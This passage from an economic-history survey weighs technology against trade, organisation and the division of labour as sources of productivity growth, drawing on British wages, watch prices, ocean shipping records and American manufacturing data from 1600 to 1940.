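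In their preferred model, which also includes capital, productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. The most likely decade for the start of growth is 1600, but the date is uncertain. In their simple model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60%, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73%.

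Broadberry and Zhai disagree about the Middle Ages, finding strong TFP growth in Britain after the Black Death and again from the mid-seventeenth century. The disagreement probably depends on how much of the survivors' higher income is attributed to the extra land each had. At a value of 0.70, land accounts for a great deal of the increase, and almost nothing is left for productivity.

### Trade and towns before the inventions

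Productivity grew by 2% per decade between 1600 and 1760, or about 37% in total. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny dates from 1764, and Richard Arkwright's water frame and James Watt's improved steam engine from 1769, so none of them contributed to this rise. Bouscasse and colleagues say that their measure reflects institutions, international trade and colonial exploitation as well as technology. The measure would also rise if employers had once used coercion to hold wages below what workers produced, and gradually lost the power to do so.

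However, their method does remove one kind of Smithian growth. The Black Death halved the number of customers as well as workers, so some specialised trades presumably lost the business that had supported them. If so, wages rose less after the plague than they would have from the extra land alone, and the estimate of 0.70 already includes the effect of the lost specialisation. In the notation used earlier for world population, 0.70 is an estimate of d − s rather than d. The productivity series therefore excludes gains that came simply from having more English people to trade with, provided that specialisation responds to population within twenty years and equally strongly in every period. The series still includes gains from foreign trade, better roads and the concentration of people in towns.

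London grew from 55,000 inhabitants in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, which Bouscasse and colleagues think was probably due to international trade. English merchants sold far more woollen cloth abroad, founded the East India Company in 1600 and settled Virginia in 1607. But the spread of knowledge could also explain growth in this period. Printing spread across Europe after 1450, books became much cheaper, and more English people learned to read in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Skilled workers who fled religious persecution on the continent brought their techniques to England.

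A rough calculation suggests that moving people into towns had only a small direct effect on output per worker. The share of the population in towns of more than 10,000 people rose from about 3% in 1300 to about 20% in 1800, and Clark estimates that town wages were up to 25% above rural ones. If town workers produced 25% more than rural workers, this shift would have raised average output per worker by about 4%. This leaves out the towns' effect on people who stayed outside them. A farmer near London, for example, could specialize in what his land produced best and raise his output per day without moving.

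No similar calculation is available for trade, because the wage data do not record what people would have earned without it. The evidence is therefore consistent with Mokyr's view that most growth before 1750 was Smithian, but also with a substantial contribution from new techniques.

### Longer working years

People can also raise their incomes by working more days. Most estimates of yearly incomes in the past multiply a day's wage by 250 days, for lack of a better figure. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) avoided this assumption by collecting data on 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year, mainly from estate, farm and household accounts. Many of these men also received food and lodging, which the historians valued at the cost of a standard basket of goods.

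Real incomes estimated from the pay of yearly servants began a long rise in the late sixteenth century, while those estimated from day wages show little growth before the nineteenth. Humphries and Weisdorf assume that men could move between the two kinds of job, so that both brought in about the same over a year. They can then estimate how many days labourers worked by comparing the two kinds of pay. If a labourer earned 4 pence a day and a yearly servant's pay and keep were worth 600 pence, the labourer needed 150 days of work to earn as much. They conclude that day labourers worked about four days a week before the Black Death, only two or three after it, and well over 300 days a year by the Industrial Revolution.

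If workers go from four days a week to six and produce as much each day as before, yearly output per worker rises by half. Growth in GDP per person would then overstate the pace of innovation, because nobody has learned anything new. The economic historian Jan de Vries argues that people chose to work longer because merchants offered new goods worth buying. If so, the longer working year was partly another result of market expansion. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether workers chose the longer year or had to accept it, for example because they had more dependants or had lost other ways of making a living.

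Yet a longer working year cannot explain the productivity growth that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson found, because they measured pay by the day. The extra work implies faster productivity growth, because more days of labour on the same land should have pushed daily wages down, but wages held up. When Bouscasse and colleagues included the changing number of days, their estimate rose from 2% to 3% per decade for 1600 to 1800, and from 5% to 6% for the period after 1810.

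Historians still disagree about how much the working year lengthened. If yearly servants accepted lower pay in return for security, comparing their pay with day wages makes the day labourer's year look too short. Humphries and Weisdorf tested this by assuming that day labourers earned 25% more per year than yearly servants just after the plague and 5% more by 1700, and the trend in incomes hardly changed. Separate evidence also suggests that the working year lengthened, since some medieval workers worked 165 days a year and some workers around 1800 worked as many as 330. But an earlier study by Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf found only modest changes, and Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, sees no good reason to prefer the new wage series to the older ones.

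### Famous inventions and slow growth

In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person grew by 1.5% a year in the early nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised such figures sharply downward in the 1980s. Sturgill and Giedeman (2016), in *Factor Shares, Economic Growth, and the Industrial Revolution*, recount that Harley thought earlier historians had given too much weight to cotton or to foreign trade, while Crafts found that they had used the wrong price indices to correct for inflation. By 1992, Crafts and Harley put TFP growth at only 0.1% a year from 1760 to 1801 and 0.35% from 1801 to 1831. In 2014, Crafts estimated 0.4% a year for both 1760–1800 and 1800–1830. Even this is slow by modern standards, and close to the 5% per decade that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson found for the years after 1810.

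Crafts and Harley accepted that the inventions were important and that British society changed profoundly. Their explanation is that rapid technological progress was at first confined to a few industries. A country's productivity growth is roughly the sum of each industry's productivity growth multiplied by its weight in the economy. The economist Deirdre McCloskey estimated that productivity in cotton grew by 2.6% a year from 1780 to 1860, a nearly eightfold increase. If cotton made up 5% of the economy throughout and nothing else improved, national productivity would grow by 0.13% a year, or 11% over those eighty years. It would grow by the same amount if every industry improved by 0.13% a year, although the history of invention would look completely different.

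Steam power also took a long time to spread. Watt patented his engine in 1769, but Crafts dates the steam age to the years after 1830, when TFP growth reached 0.6% to 0.8% a year. On Mokyr's definition, the new knowledge dates from 1769. It appeared in the productivity figures two generations later, once factories, mines and railways had installed enough engines to affect the total.

Wages make the period look even worse, because population growth was holding them down. Britain's population grew by 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year over the next fifty years. Crafts calculates that growth on this scale would in earlier times have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, the average worker's real earnings rose by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820. That was a small gain for fifty years of famous inventions, but avoiding the fall was itself an achievement. Trade may explain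 part of this, since a country that can import food depends less on its own farmland.

### When the income shares change

Growth accounting weights each input by its share of national income. Economists usually keep those shares fixed, but the shares changed considerably in industrialising Britain. According to Crafts, profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, while the share of land rents fell and labour's share changed little.

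Suppose output grows by 2% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and ignore land. If capital's share is 0.35, TFP growth is 0.3% a year. If the share is 0.25, TFP growth is 0.5%, because fast-growing capital gets less weight. Historians of the period have often used 0.35 or more, but in Clark's data capital's share was 0.27 in 1860 and lower for most of the preceding century. When Sturgill and Giedeman replaced the fixed shares with Clark's changing ones, estimated productivity growth was higher in seven of the ten decades between 1760 and 1860, and in two of those seven it went from negative to positive.

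Changing the shares had the opposite effect for Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, and a much larger one. They used rents to measure how much production still depended on land. Workers and capital multiplied after 1760, so rents should have risen sharply if production had depended on land as heavily as before, but they rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues concluded that a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but by only 0.29% in 1860. The table gives their estimates of productivity growth per decade as they added each refinement.

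| Model | 1600 to the early nineteenth century | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Capital included | 3% | 16% |
| Land matters less after 1760 | 2% | 5% |
| Changing days of work also included | 3% | 6% |

The fall from 16% to 5% comes from the shape of the wage curve. In the model with capital, productivity must rise 45% to keep wages from falling when the population doubles if land matters as much as it did before 1760, but only 22% if land's importance is at its 1860 level. Because the population was growing so fast, this change removes most of the estimated productivity growth.

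But land mattered less largely because of the steam engine, which used coal to do work that had required land to feed horses and people. Energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, and nearly all of the increase came from coal. Bouscasse and colleagues call land's declining importance a structural change and accept that a less detailed model would count it as productivity. Sturgill and Giedeman describe machines that replace labour or land as technological progress that changes the factor shares themselves. A measure of new knowledge should include steam even though it worked by reducing the need for land, so 5% per decade is too low.

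Counting the whole change as technology would instead overstate technological progress. A country that imports grain and exports cloth also comes to rely less on its own land, even if its farmers and weavers use the same methods as before. A change in shares, like the residual, therefore does not necessarily reflect new technology.

### Temin's test from trade

In *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), the economic historian Peter Temin looked for evidence outside the productivity figures. He argued that if technology advanced in only a few industries, the pattern should be visible in Britain's foreign trade.

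His argument uses David Ricardo's theory of trade, extended to many goods. Suppose British and foreign workers can each make one hat a day and earn the same wage. British inventors then transform cotton spinning. Cotton firms sell all over the world, hire more workers and bid up British wages until they are, say, 20% higher than wages abroad. British hat firms have to match those wages, but their workers still make one hat a day, so a British hat now costs 20% more than a foreign one. British shops buy hats abroad, and the hatters find work in cotton. The same should happen in every trade that did not improve, so if technology advanced only in cotton, iron and a few other industries, Britain should have exported those industries' products and imported most other manufactures.

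In fact, Britain exported other manufactures throughout the first half of the nineteenth century. Temin concluded that many industries must also have been improving fast enough to compete despite higher wages, as an older generation of historians had believed. His test has the advantage of needing no estimates of capital, income shares or national output. It can also detect small improvements in dozens of minor trades, which growth accounting can easily miss, because they would affect the prices that foreign buyers compared.

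Harley and Crafts replied in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (2000) with a computable general equilibrium model, in which a computer jointly solves equations for production, demand and trade in every sector. They confined rapid technological progress to a few industries, as in their own account, and added diminishing returns in farming, which Temin's model lacked. Each extra worker on British land therefore added less food than the one before. In the simulation, Britain imported food for its growing population and still exported other manufactures.

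Britain's fixed farmland could not feed or usefully employ its growing population, so the country needed foreign grain and had workers to spare for industry. It could pay for the grain with cotton cloth, but foreigners would buy more cloth only at lower prices. Crafts notes that the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840. In these conditions, hatters could go on selling abroad without improving their methods, because Britain's comparative disadvantage was in food.

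As the reply to Temin shows, exports of hats do not prove that hatmaking had improved, since population growth and scarce land can produce the same trade. But the simulation shows only that a narrow Industrial Revolution could have produced Britain's exports. Small improvements in many industries could have produced much the same exports. Sturgill and Giedeman cite Clark's finding that most productivity growth took place in textiles, and report that few historians now share Temin's view. Trade data cannot settle how broad the Industrial Revolution was, and better evidence comes from particular industries outside textiles and iron.

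### The price of stolen watches

Adam Smith chose watches as his example of technological progress. He thought a watch movement that had cost twenty pounds in the mid-seventeenth century might cost twenty shillings in his own time, a fall of 95%. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2015), in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, checked this claim using the records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Thieves often stole watches, and at each trial the owner put a value on the stolen watch. The records from 1685 to 1810 list over 3,200 stolen watches.

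The two economists adjusted the values for inflation and estimated the trend from 1710 to 1809 for 1,953 silver and 281 gold watches. Both kinds became 1.3% cheaper each year, a fall of almost three-quarters over a century. A typical silver watch fell from about £6 to about £2 in 1750 prices. Cheap and expensive silver watches fell at nearly the same rate, so a few luxury pieces do not explain the trend.

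Quality probably improved as well. If a watch better than three-quarters of those sold in the 1710s was only as good as an average one in the 1770s, the price of a given quality fell by 2% a year, or 87% over a century. This is near Smith's figure, but it depends on an assumption about quality that we cannot test with court records. The sample is also biased, because victims had to bring most prosecutions themselves, and as watches became cheaper, fewer thefts of cheap ones were worth prosecuting. Expensive watches are therefore overrepresented in later years, and prices probably fell more steeply than the records show. After 1810 the Old Bailey heard mainly the more serious cases, so its records are no longer a reliable guide to prices.

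Most of the cost of a silver watch was labour, and real wages were roughly constant, so the fall in price is a fair guide to the growth of output per worker in watchmaking. Crafts and Harley estimate that labour productivity across British industry grew by only 0.26% a year from 1759 to 1801. Output per worker in watchmaking, which most histories of the Industrial Revolution leave out, grew about five times as fast, decades before the spinning jenny. This supports Temin's belief that progress reached beyond the famous sectors, although one industry cannot show how many others resembled it.

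Kelly and Ó Gráda credit the fall in watch prices to better tools and a finer division of labour. By 1672 watchmakers were cutting gear wheels by machine, and around 1740 the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman developed crucible steel, which made better springs and files. Masters also divided the work among more specialists. In 1817 a Coventry watchmaker told Parliament that the trade had 102 branches, including wheel makers, wheel finishers, pinion makers and balance makers. The market was large enough to occupy them all, since England had already been producing nearly 200,000 watches a year in the late eighteenth century.

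We cannot tell from the price of a watch how much each cause contributed. Suppose a watch takes 100 hours to make. A machine that cuts the wheels might save 20 hours, and so might handing the wheels to someone who makes nothing else. Either change would lower the price by about a fifth. The timing does not help much either. A sudden drop after 1740 would have suggested that Huntsman's steel was responsible, but prices fell steadily, as they would if tools spread gradually or if the trade kept adding specialists. The causes also depended on each other, since a wheel-cutting machine is a poor investment for a man who makes a few whole watches a month.

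Workshop records could better separate the effect of new tools from that of specialisation. If a master had already divided his work among specialists before he bought a wheel-cutting machine, the change in hours per watch after the purchase would give the machine's effect. Comparing large and small workshops that used the same tools would show roughly how much specialisation contributed. The trade's history after 1815 offers another clue. English watchmakers had by then taken their tools and division of labour about as far as their scattered cottage workshops allowed, and more inventive Swiss and American firms later overtook them.

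## Ocean shipping, 1600 to 1913

Watch prices cannot be used to separate the effects of better tools from those of a finer division of labour. Technology and organisation should be easier to separate in ocean shipping, because a merchant ship's output is simple (tons carried over a distance), and captains, shipowners and customs officers kept detailed records of ships, crews and voyages. Yet two economic historians, writing twenty years apart, reached opposite conclusions about whether new technology or better organisation did more to make shipping cheaper.

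### North's calculation

North (1968) concluded in *Sources of Productivity Change in Ocean Shipping, 1600-1850* that safer seas and larger, better organised markets had done more than new ship technology to lower the cost of shipping. The press release for the 1993 Nobel Prize in economics, which North shared, describes the article as one of the most quoted works in economic history.

North began with freight rates, the prices that merchants paid to send cargo. He assumed that competition kept these rates equal to costs. Productivity growth then follows from prices alone, as Shah Mohammed and Williamson (2003), in *Freight Rates and Productivity Gains in British Tramp Shipping 1869-1950*, explain:

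productivity growth = growth of input prices − growth of freight rates

If the prices of inputs such as sailors and ships rise by 0.5% a year while freight rates fall by 0.5%, each unit of input must be moving 1% more cargo every year. Clark used the same reasoning for his England series. North put productivity growth in the mid-eighteenth century at 0.45% a year. He and many readers were surprised that the larger gains came before the major shipping inventions of the nineteenth century.

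He then looked for the causes. The cargo that each sailor moves in a year can be written as

cargo per sailor = (ship tons per sailor) × (voyages per year) × (share of the hold filled, out plus home)

An imaginary ship holds 200 tons, works 360 days a year and always leaves home full. Each round trip includes 120 days at sea.

| Situation | Crew | Days in port per round trip | Hold filled on the way home | Cargo per sailor per year |
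|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates about, little trade | 20 | 120 | 40% | 21 tons |
| Pirates gone | 14 | 120 | 40% | 30 tons |
| Faster loading as well | 14 | 60 | 40% | 40 tons |
| More return cargo as well | 14 | 60 | 75% | 50 tons |

Each sailor moves more than twice as much cargo in the last row as in the first, although the ship is the same and sails no faster.

North's list included all three changes. With fewer pirates, ships could sail with smaller crews. They also needed fewer guns and cost less to insure, according to ThinkAdvisor's obituary, *Douglass North, Nobel Winner for Economic History, Dies at 95* (2015). Larger markets allowed more specialisation and quicker turnarounds, since a merchant with steady business can have a cargo waiting when a ship arrives. Growing trade with the colonies also gave ships something to carry in both directions, whether colonial produce or emigrants.

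Gary Walton had reached similar conclusions about colonial shipping between 1675 and 1775. As *Transportation efficiency in eighteenth-century merchant vessels* (Riggs, 2021) summarises them, technology changed little, crews became smaller once the Royal Navy had eliminated piracy, and ships spent less time idle in port. *Unfreedom and Slavery under Sail*, a study of trade between the British colonies, also finds that ships trading out of Virginia spent far fewer days in port as the eighteenth century went on.

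Crew sizes are weaker evidence than time in port, because a better ship can also need fewer sailors. The historian Ralph Davis found that ships entering London carried 50% more tons per crewman in 1766 than in 1686, and he suspected an important but unidentified change in design. *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2017) describes several candidates. Shipwrights replaced four masts with three and divided the sails to make them easier to handle, and the steering wheel began to replace the clumsy whipstaff in the 1690s. Kelly and Ó Gráda complain that North simply asserted that technical progress was negligible. Ruling out technology at the start means crediting every saving in crew to something else.

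The causes could also work together. A merchant would hesitate to send a lightly manned ship through waters full of pirates, however well its sails worked, so some of the benefit of better rigging may have come only after the navy had reduced piracy.

### Cotton bales and the freight index

In *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913* (1988), Knick Harley disputed the freight rates in North's index. North used American rates, which fell steeply before metal steamships appeared. Harley compiled British rates and found that they fell only modestly before 1850, then rapidly as metal steamships came into use.

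He traced the difference to cotton, which dominated North's index. Shippers paid for cotton by weight, but cotton is so light that it fills a hold long before the ship reaches its weight limit. In the early nineteenth century, packers began to compress the bales with screw presses, and later steam presses. Suppose a press fits 50% more cotton into the same hold. If the owner earns as much per voyage as before, the rate per pound falls by a third, and North's formula gives a 50% rise in shipping productivity, even though the crew has done nothing differently and the cost of shipping grain hasn't changed.

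Whether pressing cotton counts as a productivity gain in shipping depends on how output is defined. A ship full of pressed cotton does carry more tons, but the pressing was done on land and applied to one cargo, so it is a poor guide to productivity in shipping generally. Because the improvement was also mechanical, part of the gain that North credited to organisation came from a machine he had not counted.

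Harley used surviving London customs records to estimate how tightly packers had pressed the cotton. The earliest usable records date from the 1820s, and most of the increase in density seemed complete by the late 1830s. Denser packing therefore leaves some of the fall in cotton rates unexplained. The table is based on figures Cain compiled in *Freight rates for cotton-New York to Europe*.

| Period | New York to Liverpool, pence per pound of cotton |
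|---|---|
| 1823–1825 | 0.50 |
| 1836–1840 | 0.39 |
| 1851–1855 | 0.16 |

The freight rate fell by 22% in the years when packing was improving fast, and by another 59% afterwards. These figures are for New York, only one of the cotton ports, and are not adjusted for inflation, but tighter bales are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

Traffic in the other direction may explain part of the fall in cotton rates. A ship that leaves Liverpool has to come back, so the rates for the two legs depend on each other. Suppose a round trip costs 40 shillings per ton of hold. If outward cargo brings in only 4 shillings, the shipowner must charge 36 for cotton on the way home. If emigrants later bring in 16 shillings on the outward leg, competition pushes the cotton rate down to 24. The cotton rate has fallen by a third, though the voyage costs the same. Cotton rates alone don't show whether productivity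 has risen. If the emigrants fill space that used to be empty, the ship is doing more work and North is right to count a gain from larger markets. If they only pay more than the previous outward cargo did, productivity has not changed.

Harley's British series shows when shipping became cheaper, but a flat freight rate does not prove that ships did not improve. Better ships could have offset higher wages or more expensive timber, which is why North's formula needs input prices as well as freight rates.

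### Metal ships and steam

After 1850 the case for technology is much stronger. Iron and then steel hulls made larger ships practical, and better engines burned less coal. Shah Mohammed and Williamson recalculated productivity growth for British tramp ships, which carried bulk goods wherever there was business. To account for both legs of a voyage, they added the freight rate for coal going out to the rate for bulk cargo coming home.

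Between 1871–73 and 1887–89, productivity growth in shipping explained 35% to 50% of the fall in freight rates, depending on the route. Cheaper inputs explained the rest. On the route between Britain and Bombay, productivity grew by 1.6% a year, about half of Harley's estimate of 3.1% for nearly the same years. The gap comes partly from his end points, because freight rates spiked in 1874, near the start of his period, and collapsed in 1890, at its end.

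Differences between routes support Harley's emphasis on steam. Steamships reached the Bombay route only when the Suez Canal opened in 1869. Over the next two decades, productivity grew faster there than on the routes to Alexandria and the east coast of North America, where steam was already well established. Productivity also grew quickly on the Baltic route to Riga, where steam also arrived late. But the spread of steam cannot explain why productivity growth sped up on the North American route after the late 1880s, since almost all the ships there already had steam engines.

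Larger ships are one possible explanation, but they depend on the size of the market as well as on steel. A large steamer saves money only if it doesn't have to wait months for a full cargo. *Global Trade and the Maritime Transport Revolution* reports that world trade grew by 400% between 1870 and 1913 while freight rates fell by half, and finds that the main reason for the boom in trade was rising incomes rather than cheaper shipping. Much of the extra cargo would therefore have appeared even without cheaper shipping, and some of the savings from large ships came from having enough cargo to fill them.

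In another respect, the productivity figures understate the contribution of technology. Iron hulls and more efficient shipyards made ships cheaper to buy, which explains around 25% to 35% of the fall in freight rates up to the late 1880s. North's formula treats a cheaper ship as a cheaper input and subtracts its effect. An invention in the shipyard therefore lowers freight rates without raising measured productivity in shipping, even though an invention in the cotton warehouse did raise it in North's index.

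### Speed under sail

North and Harley both inferred progress from the price of carrying cargo. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, the economists who studied stolen watches, measured the ships' performance directly. They used 280,000 daily logbook entries from British, Dutch and Spanish ships, which climate researchers had collected to reconstruct the weather at sea between 1750 and 1850. Each entry gives the ship's position and the strength and direction of the wind. Kelly and Ó Gráda used the change in position to calculate how far a ship had sailed in a day, and they compared ships from different decades in similar winds so that they would not mistake stronger winds for better design.

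In *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2018) report that British East India Company ships became about 50% faster between 1750 and 1830. Their 2017 draft put the gain at about a third, from 3.4 to 4.4 knots in a moderate breeze. Royal Navy ships improved by a similar amount. In *Speed under sail during the early industrial revolution (c. 1750–1830)*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2019) found no such progress among Dutch and Spanish ships, so the British gain is unlikely to have come from something all sailors shared, such as better knowledge of the winds.

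The speed of British ships jumped in the 1780s, when owners began to cover hulls with copper plates. Copper poisons the weed and barnacles that would otherwise grow on a hull and slow it down. In their draft, Kelly and Ó Gráda doubted that copper mattered much, because a smoother hull should help most in light winds, where they had found no improvement. In the published article, they attribute the initial rise mainly to copper and, more tentatively, later gains to better sails, rigging and hulls. For example, iron bolts and joints replaced wooden ones, so a ship could carry more sail in a strong wind without straining its timbers. The evidence that British ships became faster is good, but how much each invention contributed is less certain.

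Faster sailing would have lowered freight rates only if it led to more voyages. If the imaginary ship above sails 50% faster, its time at sea falls from 120 days to 80. It then makes 20% more voyages a year if it spends 120 days in port, and 29% more if it spends 60, so a faster hull was worth more when ports were well organised.

Stronger hulls also complicate one of North's best arguments, that insurance became cheaper because piracy declined. Insurers had to pay for ships that sank as well as those lost to pirates. Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar write that in the 1780s about 5% of British ships leaving for the United States in summer never returned. As hulls became stronger and more watertight, far fewer ships foundered in the Atlantic. A fall in insurance premiums could therefore come from the navy's suppression of piracy, better shipbuilding or both.

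The logbooks come only from warships and East Indiamen, whose owners cared less about expense than North Atlantic merchants did. Kelly and Ó Gráda accept in their draft that ordinary Atlantic freighters may have used cheaper, older methods while the navy and the East India Company advanced ship technology. North could then be right about what lowered Atlantic freight rates but wrong that ship technology stood still. By Mokyr's definition, copper plating and better hulls count as new knowledge even if most merchants could not yet afford them.

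### What counted as technology

Organisation and technology both did much to lower the cost of shipping between Europe and Asia. Peter Solar, in *Opening to the East* (2013), found that this cost fell by two-thirds from the 1770s to the 1820s. Copper sheathing and other technical improvements explain part of the fall, because they let ships make more frequent voyages and last longer. The rest came from British dominance of the Indian Ocean, which ended an arms race at sea. Merchants could then switch to smaller ships, which cost less to build and needed fewer men per ton.

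Solar, Dunn and Kane (2023), in *Shipping in the London coal trade, 1700‒1860*, used records of more than 40,000 voyages to show that sailing ships became much more productive, though at an uneven pace. They made more voyages a year with smaller crews and carried more coal for their size. Some of the change began on land, where mine owners in north-east England built wagonways, tracks on which horses pulled coal to the rivers, in the early eighteenth century, and the trade became much less seasonal. In North's calculation, the extra voyages would look like better organisation, although they depended on new equipment on land.

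North's conclusion rested on a freight index weighted towards American cotton and on a narrow definition of technology, centred on ship design. In Harley's British rates, most of the fall before 1850 disappears, leaving steam and metal hulls as the main causes of the overall decline in rates. The cotton press, which Harley excluded from improvements in shipping, was still an invention, and so were copper plates, whether or not they affected Atlantic freight rates. Changing the price index and the list of things that counted as technology was enough to reverse North's conclusion, even in an industry with unusually good records and a simple output.

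## The division of labour in American manufacturing, 1790 to 1940

In 1886 the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, reported that a man with hand tools could turn and fit one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three men who divided the work and used special machines could finish 125 to 150 in the same time. Output per man had risen 40- to 50-fold, but the effect of the machines could not be separated from that of the division of labour using Wright's figures. Later American records come closer to separating the two than freight rates or ships' logs do, because Wright's agents went on to time the individual steps of making hundreds of articles, and census takers recorded the job of nearly every worker.

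### Timing every step

In 1894 Congress asked Wright to investigate how machinery affected labour and costs, and noted that the men who remembered the old methods were dying out. The resulting Hand and Machine Labor study appeared in 1899 and fills almost 1,600 pages. For each article, Wright's agents looked for one producer using traditional hand methods and another using the most modern machine methods. They listed every step in order, with the tools, the workers, the time taken and any steam or water power. They then rescaled the times to a standard quantity, such as a dozen rakes or 100 pairs of shoes. The study covers 672 articles, 626 of them manufactured. Wright admitted that he had no way of adding up so much detail, and economic historians hardly used the study for a century.

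Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, describe the entry for men's laced shoes. Making them by hand took 72 tasks, while making them in the factory took 173, of which 80 used steam. For each customer, the shoemaker spent 54 minutes a pair carving lasts, the wooden forms around which he shaped the shoes. The factory bought standard lasts from a specialist supplier and used them for thousands of pairs, which saved about 91 hours of work per 100 pairs. That saving depended on the supplier's lathe, a market large enough to keep a last maker in business, and customers who would accept a standard size.

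Across all the manufactured articles, the factories needed on average about one-seventh of the labour time that hand production did. This probably exaggerates the gap in the economy as a whole, because the agents deliberately chose advanced factories. The hand records were also on average 27 years older than the factory records, and one dates from 1813.

### What counts as division of labour

A factory with 25 workers does not necessarily divide its labour, since each of them could make the whole article alone. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2014), in *The Division of Labor and Economies of Scale*, therefore measured it in two ways. They counted the tasks into which a producer split the work, and they calculated the share of those tasks that the average worker performed:

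share = (workers assigned to each task, added up over all tasks) ÷ (number of workers × number of tasks)

In the paper's example, two workers make something in ten tasks. One does the first four, the other does the next four, and both do the last two. Each worker does six tasks, which makes 12 in total out of a possible 20, so the share is 60%. A person working alone does every task, so the share is 100%.

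The average worker performed 53% of the tasks in hand production and 15% in machine production. Much of this difference came from the number of workers in each shop. The average worker performed 71% of the tasks in hand shops with two workers and 17% in those with six to ten, close to the 15% in machine shops of the same size. Artisans without steam engines could therefore divide their work almost as finely as small factories did if enough of them worked together. Only larger factories divided work much more finely than hand shops. In factories with more than 100 workers, the average worker performed 4% of the tasks.

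### How much each cause contributed

*Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) bases its most detailed estimate on 4,405 operations that existed in both hand and machine production. On average, an operation in machine production took 17% of the time it took by hand. Only 55% of the operations in machine production used steam or water power, but the rest also became much faster.

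They isolated the effect of power by comparing powered and unpowered operations within the same article. If a shoe factory cut leather by machine and sorted it by hand, the extra time saved in cutting measures the machine's effect. Power reduced the time for an operation by a further 65%. Because successive savings multiply, the calculation uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The average gap between hand and machine production was 1.761 in logarithms, and power contributed 1.037 on the 55.2% of operations that used it. Power therefore accounted for 1.037 × 0.552 ÷ 1.761, or 32.5%, of the gap.

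Factory owners may have bought machines for the operations where they expected to save the most time, which would make machinery look more effective than it was. To correct for this, the three historians gave an expert in the history of technology a list of the words Wright's agents used to describe operations. The expert judged which of these operations machines anywhere could have done by 1900, and included cutting and sewing but not overseeing or finishing. Using only the differences in mechanisation that this classification predicted, the historians put machinery's share at 23.5%. This second estimate is too imprecise to rule out the first.

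A further calculation added the division of labour and other differences between each pair of producers.

| Difference between machine and hand production | Share of the productivity gap |
|---|---|
| Steam or water power | 34.6% |
| Average worker performs a smaller share of operations | 10.2% |
| More operations | 6.1% |
| Output above 1,500 units | 2.4% |
| Shorter working day | 2.6% |
| Hand product of better quality | 0.5% |
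| Hand records older | 9.5% |
| Not explained by any of these | 34.1% |

The two measures of the division of labour together account for 16.3% of the gap, almost half as much as power. Atack and colleagues do not claim that these smaller shares are causal, because they had no equivalent of the expert's list for them. Hand production lagged further behind the factory in older records, by about 0.6% for each year of the record's age, so it may have been improving too.

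In 2014 the same three historians had attributed 45% of the gap to the division of labour, using the same government report but comparing whole articles instead of single operations. Doubling the number of workers went with 11% less labour time per article, but this advantage disappeared once Atack and colleagues controlled for their two measures of the division of labour. Large shops were more productive because they divided the work more finely.

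The 45% is the share of the gap that disappeared when the 2014 calculation added all these controls, including the date of the records. Multiplying out the two division-of-labour measures alone gives about 38%. The larger problem is that the calculation did not account for which operations used power. It had one indicator for hand or machine production, so if the factories that divided their work most finely also had the most machinery, some of the machinery's contribution would be counted as division of labour. The 2022 figure of 16% is more reliable for this reason, although it leaves out tasks that only factories performed.

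### Counting job titles

The 1899 study compares selected producers at roughly one date. In *Revisiting Adam Smith and the Division of Labor*, Carollo, Cohen and Huang (2025) followed specialisation across the whole American workforce from 1860 to 1940. The census asked for each person's "profession, occupation, or trade" and let people answer in their own words. Misspellings and copying errors left about 10 million different answers, which they reduced to about 10,000 standard job titles. The number of titles held by at least 100 people rose from about 800 in 1860 to more than 6,000 in 1940.

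In 1880, workers in the clothing industry called themselves hatters, vest makers, shirt makers or glove makers, after the things they made. By 1940 many were cutters, pressers, sewers and finishers, who each did one step, and the number of job titles in the industry had grown from 22 to 479. Office work also became more specialised. Managers, clerks and salespeople, whom Smith's pin workshop hardly needed, grew from 7.5% of American workers in 1860 to 23% in 1940.

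A new title does not always mean a narrower job. "Attorney" and "lawyer" count as two, and a "labourer" may do one precise thing all day. To check the measure, Carollo and colleagues used a government dictionary of 1939 that described thousands of jobs. Where a county's industry had more titles, the descriptions of its jobs were shorter on average, which suggests that people there did fewer things. The workforce also grew from 7 million to 50 million, so a rare job could pass the threshold of 100 people without becoming any more common. The economists therefore also used an index that takes account of how many people hold each title:

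variety = (√e₁ + √e₂ + …)²

where each e is the share of workers with a particular title. If ten titles have equal shares, the index is 10. If 91% of workers are labourers and nine other titles have 1% each, it is only 3.4. This index also rose strongly between 1860 and 1940, as did a third measure, entropy, which gives rare titles more weight.

### Three propositions from Smith

Smith's first proposition was that larger markets allow a finer division of labour. Comparing each county with itself over time, Carollo and colleagues found that a 1% increase in population went with a 0.5% increase in the number of job titles, so a county whose population doubled gained about 42% more titles. Better access to customers elsewhere in the country had a smaller effect. Within a single industry, the effect of population was still 0.44%, so new industries arriving in growing counties don't fully explain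 it. It fell to 0.17% when they held constant the number of people the industry employed in the county. A larger population therefore seems to have increased the number of job titles mainly by supporting larger local industries.

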